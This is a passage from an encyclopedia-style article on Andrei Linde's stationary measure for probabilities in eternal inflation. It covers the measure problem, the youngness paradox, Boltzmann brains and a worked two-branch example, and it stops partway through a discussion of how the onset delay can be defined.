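# Linde's stationary measure for probabilities in eternal inflation

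## The problem of counting observers in an endless universe

The stationary measure is a rule for assigning probabilities to what observers see in an eternally inflating universe, where every possible observation happens infinitely often. It addresses the difficulty this creates, which cosmologists call the measure problem. Andrei Linde, a cosmologist at Stanford University, proposed the rule in *Towards a gauge invariant volume-weighted probability measure for eternal inflation* (2007) and developed it with Vitaly Vanchurin and Sergei Winitzki in *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse* (2008). The rule compares different kinds of region at equal times after each began its steady exponential growth, instead of at equal times after the start of the universe.

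### Eternal inflation

Inflation is a burst of accelerated expansion that most cosmologists think came before the hot, dense stage usually called the big bang. During inflation, a field that fills space has a large energy density that barely falls as space expands. The expansion is therefore exponential, with lengths growing as $\exp(Ht)$ and volumes as $\exp(3Ht)$, where the Hubble rate $H$ is the rate at which space expands. Inflation ends in a region when the field's energy there turns into hot matter and radiation.

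A vacuum is a stable or long-lived state of the fields, with its own energy density and apparent laws of physics. A high-energy vacuum decays much as a radioactive substance does, but it also inflates as it decays. Alan Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* (2007) illustrates the result with a bar of high-energy vacuum. Suppose a third of the bar decays in the time it takes lengths to triple. The remaining two thirds, stretched threefold, are then as long as two of the original bars. The amount doubles again in each later interval, so the vacuum never runs out. Every interval also leaves behind more regions where inflation has ended and one vacuum has settled, which Guth calls pocket universes.

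The general condition is that the vacuum should decay more slowly than it expands. In *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011), Ben Freivogel writes it as $\Gamma \lesssim H^4$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of decays per unit volume and unit time. This means that fewer than about one decay should occur in a region of size $1/H$ during a time $1/H$, in units where the speed of light is 1. These decays happen by quantum tunnelling, which tends to be exponentially slow, so the condition is easy to meet.

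Linde showed in 1986 that inflation can also go on forever when the field rolls down a smooth slope, without a long-lived vacuum at the top. During one interval $1/H$, volume grows by a factor of $e^3$, so one region becomes about 20. Quantum jumps push the field up the slope in some of these regions. If the chance of ending up higher exceeds one in 20, the number of regions at or above the starting height increases, and inflation always continues somewhere.

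Pocket universes can differ from one another. String theory seems to allow an enormous number of vacua, perhaps $10^{500}$, and eternal inflation has unlimited time to produce all of them. The total volume of each kind of region eventually grows as $\exp(3H_{\max}t)$, where $H_{\max}$ is the fastest available rate, because decays of the fastest-growing vacuum keep producing all the slower kinds. The ratios between these volumes then stay fixed, and this late stage is called the stationary regime. *From the Big Bang Theory to the Theory of a Stationary Universe* (1993), by Andrei Linde, Dmitri Linde and Arthur Mezhlumian, applies this result to regions with a density as low as ours, about $10^{-29}$ grams per cubic centimetre. Their total volume grows exactly as fast as the volume in which inflation is just ending, with a lag of some ten billion years.

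### Counting when both totals are infinite

Suppose the energy density of empty space differs from one pocket universe to another. What value should an observer expect to measure? The natural procedure is to count how many observers find each value:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of observers who see result A and $p_A$ is the probability of seeing it. Regions without observers don't affect $p_A$ because they add nothing to the count.

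The rule rests on typicality, the assumption that we may reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who share our data. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, argue that ordinary laboratory science already depends on it. Imagine two theories that predict opposite results for the spin of an electron, each allowing the other result with a tiny probability $\epsilon$. One measurement seems enough to discard one of the theories. But if the universe contains far more than $1/\epsilon$ laboratories running the same experiment, then both results turn up somewhere whichever theory is true. Our single result counts as evidence only if we treat our laboratory as a random pick from all of them. (James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, among others, reject this reasoning.)

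The rule breaks down in an eternally inflating universe because $n_A$ and $n_B$ are both infinite. Even a single decaying vacuum produces pocket universes without end, and each one that forms by tunnelling is spatially infinite inside, so it contains either no observers or infinitely many.

Infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, and Guth shows the ambiguity with whole numbers. In their usual order, half of them are odd. They can also be listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the fraction of odd numbers among the first N entries approaches 2/3 as N grows. With three odd numbers before each even one, the fraction would approach 3/4.

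With whole numbers, one can at least insist that the usual order is the right one. The obvious order for pocket universes is the order in which they formed, but two of them generally form so far apart that no signal could travel from one birth to the other. Relativity then allows different observers to disagree about which came first. These disagreements do not average out in a large sample, as Alexander Vilenkin explains in *A measure of the multiverse* (2006). The volume grows exponentially, so at any moment a substantial part of it lies in pocket universes that have only just formed. A small change in the definition of "the same moment" changes which of these new universes are counted, and they make up too large a share of the total to ignore.

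### The proper-time cutoff and the youngness paradox

A measure is a rule that turns these infinite numbers into definite relative probabilities. Most measures do it with a cutoff, a boundary that leaves a finite set to count, which one then pushes to infinity. The simplest cutoff uses proper time, the time that a clock carried along with the expansion shows. Start with a finite patch of space and let freely falling clocks leave it, all set to zero. An event happens "at time $t$" if the clock passing through it reads $t$. Count the observers of each type up to time $t$, take the ratio, and let $t$ grow:

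$$\frac{n_A(t)}{n_B(t)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p_A}{p_B} \quad \text{as } t \text{ grows without limit}$$

The limit exists and does not depend on the initial patch, because all the counts grow at the same rate in the stationary regime. There is a technical gap where the paths of neighbouring clocks cross, because a single event then has two times. Freivogel does not think this is worth worrying about, given the proposal's other problems.

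Linde and collaborators developed this cutoff between 1986 and 1994, and they trace it to his first paper on eternal inflation in a slowly rolling field. The 1993 paper worked out how volume divides among regions with different properties once the stationary regime sets in. It also conceded that the resulting distributions depend on whether time is labelled by proper time, which clocks measure, or by scale-factor time, which tracks the amount of expansion. *Do We Live in the Center of the World?* (1994), by the same three authors, drew predictions from the proper-time version. In Guth's summary, it concluded that we should be very near the centre of a spherical region of low density.

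That was an odd prediction, and a more general one turned out to be fatal. New pocket universes form at a rate proportional to $\exp(3H_{\max}t)$. Stop the count at time $t_c$ and ask how many pocket universes have reached age $a$ by then. Only those that formed before $t_c - a$ qualify, and their number is proportional to $\exp[3H_{\max}(t_c - a)]$. So for two ages $a_1 < a_2$,

$$\frac{\text{number that reach age } a_1}{\text{number that reach age } a_2} = \exp[3H_{\max}(a_2 - a_1)].$$

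The cutoff time has cancelled, so taking it to infinity does not help. A slightly later birth is favored by a factor that depends on the age difference in units of $1/H_{\max}$, which is an extremely short time. If the fastest vacuum expands about as fast as physics allows, $1/H_{\max}$ is close to the Planck time, roughly $10^{-43}$ seconds.

Bousso and colleagues estimate the effect for our own vacuum, taking our pocket universe to be 13.7 billion years old. The gap between 13 and 13.7 billion years is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, which makes the exponent about $10^{60}$, so there should be around $\exp(10^{60})$ observers at 13 billion years for each one at 13.7 billion. Younger pocket universes may each hold somewhat fewer observers, but nothing in astrophysics could offset a factor that large. The conclusion does not depend on using the Planck time. In *Inflationary Paradigm after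 Planck 2013* (2013), Guth, David Kaiser and Yasunori Nomura assume a growth time of $10^{-37}$ seconds, a million times longer, and still find that pocket universes 14 billion years old are suppressed by a factor of about $10^{-10^{55}}$.

This is the youngness paradox, the false prediction that observers should find their universe much younger and hotter than ours. Observers can't see the universe's age directly, but they can measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe, which cools as space expands and is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Under the proper-time cutoff, almost every observer should measure a higher temperature. Even 13 billion years is far too old, because observers at any given age are far outnumbered by those one minute younger. The same reasoning extends down to freak observers who fluctuate into existence in the hot early stage, the "Boltzmann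 babies" of the paper's title.

Guth argues that a civilisation one second more advanced than ours needs a pocket universe at least one second older, and that such pocket universes are rarer by a factor of about $\exp(10^{37})$. We could then be almost certain that no civilisation in the visible universe is more advanced than ours. He says this might explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but he thinks it more likely that the probability rule is wrong.

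A toy model in Guth's earlier *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* (2000) supports that diagnosis. Pocket universes form in exponentially growing numbers, and each has inhabitants spread evenly over a long, fixed lifetime. Counting everyone who lives before a cutoff time gives a sample dominated by inhabitants who live early in their universe's history, because most of the pocket universes in it formed only recently. The paradox disappears if one instead counts every pocket universe that forms before the cutoff and follows each to the end of its life. The physics is the same in both cases. Linde's resetting of the clocks also changes how observers are counted, and is one of several attempts to repair the proper-time cutoff.

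### Boltzmann brains

A measure can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by giving too much weight to the far future. In the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our orderly surroundings might be a chance fluctuation in a universe otherwise at thermal equilibrium. Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in 1931. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so an observer who arose by chance should expect no more order around her than her existence requires. The extreme case is a lone brain with false memories and nothing around it. An observer assembled by such a rare random fluctuation is called a Boltzmann brain, whereas ordinary observers arise over cosmic history, by way of stars, planets and evolution.

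The worry returns in modern cosmology because a universe with a positive vacuum energy never becomes perfectly cold. Ours would settle at a temperature equivalent to about $10^{-33}$ electronvolts. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that brains then appear at a rate of about $\exp(-10^{66})$, which is so small that it hardly matters whether the rate is per second or per billion years. The expected number in a region the size of the observable universe, over its present age, is effectively zero. But ordinary observers appear only while there are stars to support them, whereas fluctuations continue for as long as the vacuum lasts. If it lasts for $\exp(10^{122})$ seconds, the time after which a system with our vacuum's entropy would be expected to repeat itself, about $\exp(10^{122})$ brains appear. Carroll's most generous estimate for the number of ordinary observers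 is $10^{124}$.

A vacuum that decays quickly enough throughout space avoids the problem. But if it decays more slowly than it expands, which is the condition for eternal inflation, its volume keeps growing and leaves room for an unlimited number of brains. (Carroll himself doubts that an undisturbed vacuum fluctuates in the required sense.) Ordinary observers and brains are then both infinite in number, and which kind dominates depends on the measure. Linde points out that brains don't dominate under the proper-time cutoff. It gives late times so little weight that brains in the remote future hardly count. According to Bousso and colleagues, another proposal originally predicted with probability 1 that we should be isolated brains in a late, empty universe. Anyone who removes the bias towards youth therefore has to make sure that brains don't dominate as a result.

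Carroll argues that we cannot rule out being fluctuations by seeing that we are not Boltzmann brains, because larger fluctuations also produce people with bodies and telescopes, some of whom remember having just checked that the sky is still there. In a universe dominated by fluctuations, nearly all observers with exactly our data are fluctuations, so no observation could show that we are the exception. But if our memories are accidents, so is everything we believe about physics, including the measurements and calculations that led us to the theory. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable: "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed." He would give them a prior probability of zero, or close to it. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, accepts that they are unstable but thinks conventional Bayesian reasoning rules them out without that argument. On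 either view, a measure under which the brains dominate undermines the evidence for its own cosmology.

### What a satisfactory measure would have to do

Vilenkin holds on principle that the probabilities should not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the labelling of time, or on how inflation began, since the stationary regime retains no trace of it. These two requirements exclude many measures but do not single out one. He notes that a rule giving every vacuum the same probability would satisfy both.

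Proposed measures must also be tested against observation. Bousso and colleagues treat a measure like any other physical hypothesis. It should be simple, general and well defined, and it is ruled out if it contradicts what we see. A candidate must avoid the youngness paradox and not let Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. Linde and colleagues add that it has to give the right results for local experiments, such as searches for proton decay. Guth, Kaiser and Nomura similarly say that an acceptable measure should give predictions that do not differ radically from ordinary expectations where existing physics has been tested successfully.

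Several measures are now said to meet these conditions, but they do not all give the same probabilities. How much that matters depends on the question. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, although it studies a model with a single final vacuum, where the problem is milder. For universes with many vacua, *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) finds no consensus on a natural measure, and Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still describes the measure problem as unsolved.

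## How the stationary measure computes a probability

Linde's rule differs from the proper-time cutoff only in when one compares the volumes of different kinds of region. The calculation in Linde's 2007 paper depends on how fast each vacuum expands, how often it decays into the others, and how much inflation follows each decay.

Linde tracks physical volume. An alternative is to mark a set of points at the beginning, ignore the expansion, and ask which vacuum each point ends up in. Linde objects that if the universe began at roughly the Planck size, below which nobody knows how to tell two points apart, it held only a few points to mark, far fewer than there are people on Earth. Protons and galaxies appeared only after inflation, in numbers proportional to the volume it had created.

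### The master equation

Let $V_j(t)$ be the total volume, at time $t$, of all regions in vacuum $j$. Linde and colleagues use a "master equation" for its rate of change:

$$\frac{dV_j}{dt} = 3H_j^{\beta}V_j - \sum_i \Gamma_{j\to i}V_j + \sum_i \Gamma_{i\to j}V_i$$

The term $3H_j^{\beta}V_j$ is the expansion of vacuum $j$ at its own Hubble rate. Decays of $j$ into other vacua remove volume at the rates $\Gamma_{j\to i}$, and decays of other vacua into $j$ add volume at the rates $\Gamma_{i\to j}$. Regions that decay into a vacuum with negative energy density collapse and never return, so these decays appear in the equation only as a loss.

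Linde considers a family of time variables, labeled by the exponent $\beta$, in which a short interval $dt$ equals $H^{1-\beta}d\tau$. Here $d\tau$ is the interval on a clock that moves with the expansion, and $H$ is in Planck units. With $\beta = 1$, $t$ is proper time. With $\beta = 0$, $t$ is scale-factor time, which advances by one unit whenever lengths grow by a factor of $e$. The volume grows by a factor $\exp(3H\,d\tau)$ during the interval, and $H\,d\tau = H^{\beta}dt$, so the expansion term contains $H^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 0$ the term is $3V_j$ for every vacuum, so expanding faster gives a vacuum no advantage.

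A toy model in Winitzki's *Time-reparametrization invariance in eternal inflation* shows how much can depend on the choice of time variable. A square patch of space inflates, while parts of it drop out of inflation at a small constant rate and expand more slowly from then on. Nearly all of the area is still inflating if one adds it up at equal proper times, however late, but nearly all of it has eventually stopped if one adds it up in the same spacetime at equal scale-factor times.

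### Growth at the rate of the fastest vacuum

Call the vacuum with the highest Hubble rate $h$, and suppose that $H_{\max}^{\beta}$ is much larger than every other $H_j^{\beta}$ and all the decay rates. Decay and inflow then barely affect $h$, and its volume grows as $V_h(t) = V_h(0)\exp(3H_{\max}^{\beta}t)$. Every other vacuum receives an inflow $\Gamma_{h\to j}V_h$, which grows at the same pace and soon outweighs anything that vacuum $j$ adds by its own expansion. The master equation reduces to $dV_j/dt = \Gamma_{h\to j}V_h$. If $V_j$ starts at zero, the solution is

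$$V_j(t) = \frac{\Gamma_{h\to j}}{3H_{\max}^{\beta}}\,V_h(t)\left[1 - \exp(-3H_{\max}^{\beta}t)\right].$$

The bracket approaches 1 within a time of about $1/H_{\max}^{\beta}$. From then on, $V_j$ is a constant fraction of $V_h$, and the stationary regime has begun. Space inside vacuum $j$ may expand very slowly, but its total volume grows at the fastest rate available because most of it arrived recently. Similarly, a town with few births can grow as fast as a fast-growing neighbour if a constant share of the neighbour's people move there every year.

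Linde had worked this out for proper time in *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, before he proposed the reset. He found that the rate of loss into collapsing vacua drops out of the ratios. He also considered a landscape with many vacua near the top and fairly frequent jumps between them, treating these vacua together as a "highland" whose combined growth determines how fast everything below grows. The starting point doesn't matter either. A universe that begins in a slow vacuum expands slowly until some region jumps up to $h$, and the descendants of that region then overtake all the rest.

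If two vacua $i$ and $j$ both form by decay of $h$, the ratio of their volumes is $\Gamma_{h\to i}/\Gamma_{h\to j}$, which does not depend on $\beta$. The choice of time has no serious effect on the result as long as tunnelling is the only process.

### Why new volume counts

The volume $V_j$ is still not quite what one needs in order to count ordinary observers. A pocket universe has stars for a limited period, after which it becomes nearly empty, but its empty space goes on expanding and adding to $V_j$. Linde therefore counts only the volume within some finite age, for instance between 1 and 100 billion years after the pocket universe formed. The amount of such volume follows the inflow $Q_j$, the total new volume that has entered vacuum $j$:

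$$\frac{dQ_j}{dt} = \sum_i \Gamma_{i\to j}V_i$$

Each pocket universe goes through its hot early stage once, so the number of ordinary observers who have appeared by time $t$ is proportional to $Q_j(t)$. The equation for $Q_j$ has no expansion term because old, empty space produces no more observers. It has no loss term because a later decay does not reduce the number who have already appeared.

Volume and inflow can rank vacua in opposite orders. In a two-vacuum example from Linde's earlier paper, the faster-expanding vacuum holds almost all the volume, but almost all the inflow goes to the slower one, because upward jumps are so rare. If the slower vacuum has an energy density like ours, its inflow is larger by a factor of about $10^{10^{120}}$.

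For two slow vacua that form from the same parent, the distinction does not change the leading result, and $Q_i/Q_j$ is again $\Gamma_{h\to i}/\Gamma_{h\to j}$. Bousso and colleagues note that the total number of observations up to a given time and the rate of new ones at that time grow by the same exponential, so both give the same ratios in the late-time limit.

### The delay from slow roll

Tunnelling passes the parent vacuum's growth on to its descendants almost immediately, but slow roll takes time. Linde considers a parent vacuum with a barrier on each side. The field tunnels through one barrier, arrives at the top of a gentle slope and rolls slowly down. The region keeps inflating during the roll and cannot become hot until the field reaches the bottom.

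Suppose the slow roll on branch $j$ lasts a time $\Delta t_j$ and produces $N_j$ e-folds, and let $V_j$ now stand for the volume in which inflation has just ended on that branch. Until $t = \Delta t_j$ there is none. Afterwards, up to a constant factor common to all branches,

$$V_j(t) = V_h(0)\,\Gamma_{h\to j}\,e^{3N_j}\exp\left[3H_{\max}^{\beta}(t - \Delta t_j)\right].$$

The factor $e^{3N_j}$ is the growth of each region during its slow roll. It is a physical amount of stretching and does not depend on how one labels time. The last factor is the growth of the parent vacuum, which shows up on this branch with a delay. At equal times the ratio of two branches is

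$$\frac{V_i(t)}{V_j(t)} = \frac{\Gamma_{h\to i}\,e^{3N_i}}{\Gamma_{h\to j}\,e^{3N_j}}\,\exp\left[3H_{\max}^{\beta}(\Delta t_j - \Delta t_i)\right].$$

The delays remain after the time $t$ cancels. The same penalty on a late start produces the youngness paradox, and the size of the penalty depends exponentially on $\beta$. According to Linde, this dependence was the main reason many cosmologists looked for a different measure.

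### Resetting the clocks

Linde traces the problem to the beginning of the process, when comparing the two branches makes little sense if one has produced hot regions and the other has not. His earlier proposal took the late-time limit immediately, which hid this mismatch but did not remove it. He calls that proposal incomplete and likens it to comparing apples with "the trunks of the trees".

His remedy is to start a separate clock for each type when that type enters the stationary regime, and to compare all types at the same reading of their own clocks. If $u$ is the reading on the reset clocks, the rule for the numbers of observers $n_j$ is

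$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \lim_{u\to\infty}\frac{n_i(\Delta t_i + u)}{n_j(\Delta t_j + u)}.$$

In the stationary regime every $n_j$ grows as $\exp(3H_{\max}^{\beta}t)$, so the reset multiplies the equal-time ratio by

$$\exp\left[3H_{\max}^{\beta}(\Delta t_i - \Delta t_j)\right].$$

Here $\Delta t_j$ is the onset delay of type $j$. In models where random fluctuations can be ignored, Linde and colleagues take it to be the earliest time at which a pocket universe of type $j$ can exist. Bousso and colleagues object that the 2007 proposal gave no general rule for finding this delay. In the two-branch model, it is the duration of the slow roll.

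The new exponential is exactly the inverse of the one that the delay produced. If a given hot volume contains equally many observers on both branches, what remains is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{\Gamma_{h\to i}\,e^{3N_i}}{\Gamma_{h\to j}\,e^{3N_j}}.$$

The probability of a type of region is therefore proportional to the rate of tunnelling towards it and to the growth of volume during slow roll. Expansion of the parent vacuum before tunnelling does not count. *Self-Organised Localisation* (2021) describes the reset in the same way, synchronising the branches from their creation by tunnelling and undoing the earlier expansion.

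The reset changes a probability only when the delays differ. In the model of *Hierarchies from Landscape Probability Gradients and Critical Boundaries* (2023), the onset comes at the same time for every value of the fields in question, so the stationary measure gives the same distribution as the ordinary proper-time count. The measure therefore suits physicists who want the growth of volume to favour some property of the vacuum without also favouring younger regions. For example, Chattopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Gupta use it in *Cosmological selection of a small weak scale from large vacuum energy* (2024) to argue that most of the volume should have a small weak scale, the energy that sets the masses of the W and Z particles. In their model the vacuum energy is highest where that scale is small, so those regions expand fastest.

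### A worked example

*Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (Linde and Noorbala, 2010) uses a two-branch model to isolate the effect of the delay. The field tunnels left or right at equal rates, and the two final vacua have the same particle physics and energy density. The branches differ only in the length of the slow roll. Linde and Noorbala count the volume that has reached the stage of galaxy formation. Galaxies take equally long to form after inflation in both branches, so this time cancels in the ratio of the two volumes.

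Let $H_s$ be the Hubble rate during slow roll. An extra e-fold takes a time $1/H_s^{\beta}$, during which the volume of the parent vacuum grows by a factor of $\exp[3(H_{\max}/H_s)^{\beta}]$. Without the reset, and neglecting the decay rate of the parent, their formula becomes

$$\frac{V_{\text{long}}}{V_{\text{short}}} = \exp\left\{3\left[1 - \left(\frac{H_{\max}}{H_s}\right)^{\beta}\right](N_{\text{long}} - N_{\text{short}})\right\}.$$

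For example, a parent vacuum might expand ten times as fast as the slow roll, with 70 e-folds on one branch and 60 on the other. The ten extra e-folds enlarge each region on the longer branch by a factor of $e^{30}$. They also take a proper time of $10/H_s = 100/H_{\max}$, during which the parent vacuum grows by a factor of $e^{300}$. The longer branch therefore ends up with a volume smaller by a factor of $e^{270}$.

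| Choice of time | Gain from the longer roll | Effect of the later start | Ratio of longer to shorter branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ (proper time) | $e^{30}$ | $e^{-300}$ | $e^{-270} \approx 10^{-117}$ |
| $\beta = 1/2$ | $e^{30}$ | $e^{-94.9}$ | $e^{-64.9} \approx 10^{-28}$ |
| $\beta = 0$ (scale-factor time) | $e^{30}$ | $e^{-30}$ | 1 |
| Any of these, with clocks reset | $e^{30}$ | none | $e^{30} \approx 10^{13}$ |

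The physics is identical in every row. At $\beta = 0$ gain and loss cancel exactly, but at $\beta = 1/10$ the longer branch has only about 1/2,400 of the shorter branch's volume. For negative $\beta$ the longer branch has more volume. Linde and Noorbala remark that an optimist could take this sensitivity to $\beta$ as a sign that $\beta = 0$ is special, while a pessimist could take it as a sign that the whole family of cutoffs is unstable.

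The reset gives the same ratio whichever of these times one uses. A rule that gave both branches equal weight would also be independent of $\beta$, so this independence alone does not make $10^{13}$ the right answer. The argument for Linde's number depends on the idea that more volume means more observers, and that a late start is no reason to discount them.

### An extra vacuum on the path

Linde points out that his result for the two-branch model agrees with that of a rival measure by Vilenkin and collaborators. The agreement ends if one of the paths contains an additional vacuum. Suppose that $h$ decays directly into vacuum $A$, but reaches vacuum $B$ only through an intermediate vacuum $I$, which also inflates. In the stationary regime the volume of $I$ is $V_h\,\Gamma_{h\to I}/(3H_{\max}^{\beta})$, and the master equation gives

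$$\frac{Q_B}{Q_A} = \frac{\Gamma_{h\to I}\,\Gamma_{I\to B}}{3H_{\max}^{\beta}\,\Gamma_{h\to A}}.$$

The second tunnelling event multiplies the probability of $B$ by the exponentially small rate $\Gamma_{I\to B}$, and this suppression does not involve slow roll. In Linde's picture, volume flows down from the top along the path of least resistance, and an extra barrier slows the flow.

Garriga, Schwartz-Perlov and colleagues, in *Probabilities in the inflationary multiverse*, studied the same arrangement with the rival measure. They count only pocket universes that grew from more than a minimum share of the initial patch, then let that minimum shrink to zero. The resulting ratio of $A$ to $B$ depends on which inflating vacuum, $h$ or $I$, lasts longer, measured in e-folds. If $I$ decays much faster than $h$, the ratio is close to $\Gamma_{h\to A}/\Gamma_{h\to I}$, as if $h$ decayed straight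 into $B$. If $I$ outlasts $h$, the ratio is zero, because regions of $I$ go on producing pocket universes of type $B$ long after production of $A$ has fallen behind.

So an extra barrier can make $B$ exponentially rare under one measure and overwhelmingly common under the other. Under Linde's measure, the fastest-expanding vacuum, $h$, determines the probabilities, however long $I$ lasts. The count by Garriga and colleagues gives no extra weight to fast expansion, so the longest-lived vacuum determines the probabilities instead. Agreement between measures in a simple model is therefore weak evidence that they will agree in a realistic one.

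### The limits of the calculation

Linde keeps only exponentially large or small factors. For example, he drops the factor $\frac{4\pi}{3}H_i^{\beta-4}$ from the full decay rate $\Gamma_{i\to j}$. Restoring it in the extra-vacuum case introduces a factor $(H_I/H_{\max})^{\beta}$ into the ratio of $B$ to $A$, so the result is independent of the choice of time, set by $\beta$, only to leading order. If $H_I$ is a hundredth of $H_{\max}$, changing $\beta$ from $1$ to $1/2$ alters the ratio tenfold, which is negligible next to typical tunnelling rates. Linde thinks the remaining dependence might vanish in a calculation without approximations, but he leaves the question open.

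A more serious failure occurs as $\beta$ approaches 0. The argument works only if $H_{\max}^{\beta}$ is much larger than the other $H_j^{\beta}$, which fails once $\beta$ falls below about $1/\ln(H_{\max}/H_j)$. For a vacuum like ours and a parent that expands at nearly the Planck rate, this threshold is roughly 0.007. At $\beta = 0$ all vacua expand equally fast, volume flows mainly out of the lowest vacuum instead of the highest, and the onset delays become exponentially long. The two-branch example does not show the problem because its final vacua collapse, so the parent has no competitor. Linde suggests using the method only when $\beta$ is not too small. He compares this to particle physics calculations that are reliable in almost every mathematical description except one, but admits that the comparison is only an argument and the matter needs more analysis.

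The time when the stationary regime begins is the hardest quantity to determine. In the two-branch model, the length of the slow roll gives the delay. In a landscape with many vacua, many routes can lead to the same vacuum, and it may be unclear when the stationary regime begins there. An error $\delta t$ in that time changes a probability ratio by a factor of $\exp(3H_{\max}^{\beta}\,\delta t)$. An error of just $10/H_{\max}^{\beta}$ would change the ratio by a factor of $e^{30}$, as much as the ten extra e-folds in the example. If eternal inflation occurs on a smooth slope, quantum jumps also make the length of the roll random. Linde found no such errors in his models without slow roll, but he thought a more accurate investigation might well reveal them.

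## Whether resetting the clocks removes the youngness paradox

Doubt about when the stationary regime begins matters most for the youngness paradox, which is usually tested against the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. We measure 2.7 K, but under the proper-time cutoff, slightly younger observers, who measure a higher temperature, outnumber us by a factor of around $\exp(10^{60})$. To resolve the paradox, resetting the clocks must make 2.7 K a typical measurement without predicting a much lower temperature.

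Before proposing the reset, Linde had suggested a simpler solution, which was to count regions at the moment inflation ends in them, ignoring how long afterwards their observers live. Bousso and colleagues object that this rule does not predict the temperature a typical observer sees. It also still gives overwhelming weight to vacua with a short period of inflation. Linde intended the reset to work even when comparing regions of quite different ages and temperatures.

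### A perfectly uniform background

Suppose first that all regions of the same age have exactly the same temperature. Temperature then works as a clock. For our pocket universe, at ages not too far from the present one, the relation is

$$\tau(T) = 13.7 \text{ billion years} \times \left(\frac{2.7\text{ K}}{T}\right)^{3/2},$$

so the temperature was 3.3 K at an age of 10 billion years. Let $f(T)$ be the number of observers who measure $T$ in a fixed, expanding portion of one pocket universe. The proper-time count multiplies $f(T)$ by $\exp[-3H_{\max}\tau(T)]$, which is the youngness paradox. But nobody can measure $T$ before some pocket universe has reached the age $\tau(T)$, so $\tau(T)$ is also the onset delay. The reset multiplies the count by $\exp[+3H_{\max}\tau(T)]$, and only $f(T)$ remains. Bousso and colleagues agree that the reset works in this idealised case.

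Linde and colleagues express the result through the volume $V(T)$ to which a region has grown by the time it cools to $T$:

$$\frac{V(T_1)}{V(T_2)} \sim \left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\right)^3.$$

A region that cools from 3.3 K to 2.7 K grows in volume by a factor of about 1.8, so the measure gives slightly more weight to the lower temperature. To get a probability, one multiplies the volume by the number of observers per unit volume, which has to come from astrophysics. Expansion lowers the density of galaxies by the same factor, so for a fixed population of galaxies even this slight difference in weight should cancel, although this conclusion is not in the paper.

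### Four definitions of the onset delay

The real background is not perfectly uniform. At any given age its temperature varies by about one part in 100,000 from place to place, and Bousso and colleagues take the chance of a larger deviation from the average $T_{\text{av}}$ to be roughly

$$\exp\left[-10^{10}\left(\frac{T - T_{\text{av}}}{T_{\text{av}}}\right)^2\right].$$

To keep the formulas simple, they ignore observers who live before 10 billion years, the age at which the average temperature is 3.3 K. An observer can see 2.7 K in two ways. She can live at 13.7 billion years, which the proper-time count suppresses exponentially with an exponent of around $10^{61}$, or she can live at 10 billion years in an extraordinarily cold spot, for which the formula above gives an exponent of only about $3 \times 10^8$. So nearly everyone who sees 2.7 K lives in a cold spot in a younger universe,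 and the temperature can no longer be used to infer the age. This raises the question of what the onset delay for 2.7 K is.

Linde's 2007 paper gave no general rule, so Bousso and colleagues tried four of their own. They had discussed the problem with Linde but did not attribute these rules to him.

The most obvious choice is the time until the *average* temperature has fallen to $T$. With $H_{\max}$ at the Planck scale, the corrected distribution becomes

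$$P(T) \propto \exp\left[10^{61}\left(\frac{3.3\text{ K}}{T}\right)^{3/2} - 10^{10}\left(\frac{T - 3.3\text{ K}}{3.3\text{ K}}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the correction for waiting, and the second is the penalty for being in a rare cold spot. The correction is about fifty orders of magnitude larger, so the most probable temperature is the lowest one possible. People in cold spots at 10 billion years get the full correction for waiting 13.7 billion years, although they did not wait that long. The average temperature is also too imprecise to serve as a clock. An ambiguity of one part in 100,000 in temperature corresponds to about 200,000 years, but the delay has to be exact to roughly a Planck time.

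Another option is to start the clock at the first observation of the given type. The actual first observation depends on accidents, such as when a particular tunnelling event happened to occur, so Bousso and colleagues use the time at which the expected number of observations reaches one. This definition breaks a basic rule of probability. Take two exclusive outcomes with uncorrected probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The compound outcome "1 or 2" should occur before either outcome taken alone, so its delay $\Delta t_{12}$ is shorter than both $\Delta t_1$ and $\Delta t_2$. The corrected probabilities, written with a capital $P$, therefore satisfy

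$$P_1 + P_2 = p_1e^{3H_{\max}\Delta t_1} + p_2e^{3H_{\max}\Delta t_2} > (p_1 + p_2)e^{3H_{\max}\Delta t_{12}} = P_{12}.$$

The size of the error depends on how the universe began. If it starts in the stationary regime with a volume proportional to $v$, their formulas give $P_i \propto p_i + 1/v$. The term $1/v$ is the same for every outcome on the list, however improbable the outcome is. It is negligible when $v$ is very large, so the youngness paradox returns. When $v$ is very small, the term dominates and all the listed outcomes become almost equally likely. A die would then show a six half the time if one lists the outcomes as "six" and "not six", but a sixth of the time if one lists all the faces.

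Linde writes that the clock starts when the stationary regime "becomes established", which suggests a third definition. The clock for each type of observation starts when the number of such observations grows at the rate $3H_{\max}$, to within a small error $\epsilon$. One then lets $\epsilon$ go to zero and discards the infinite delay that all types share. But almost all observations of any temperature, including 2.7 K, come from the youngest regions that contain observers. The counts for all temperatures therefore reach steady growth after the same delay, to within about $1/H_{\max}$, and correcting for the delay changes nothing.

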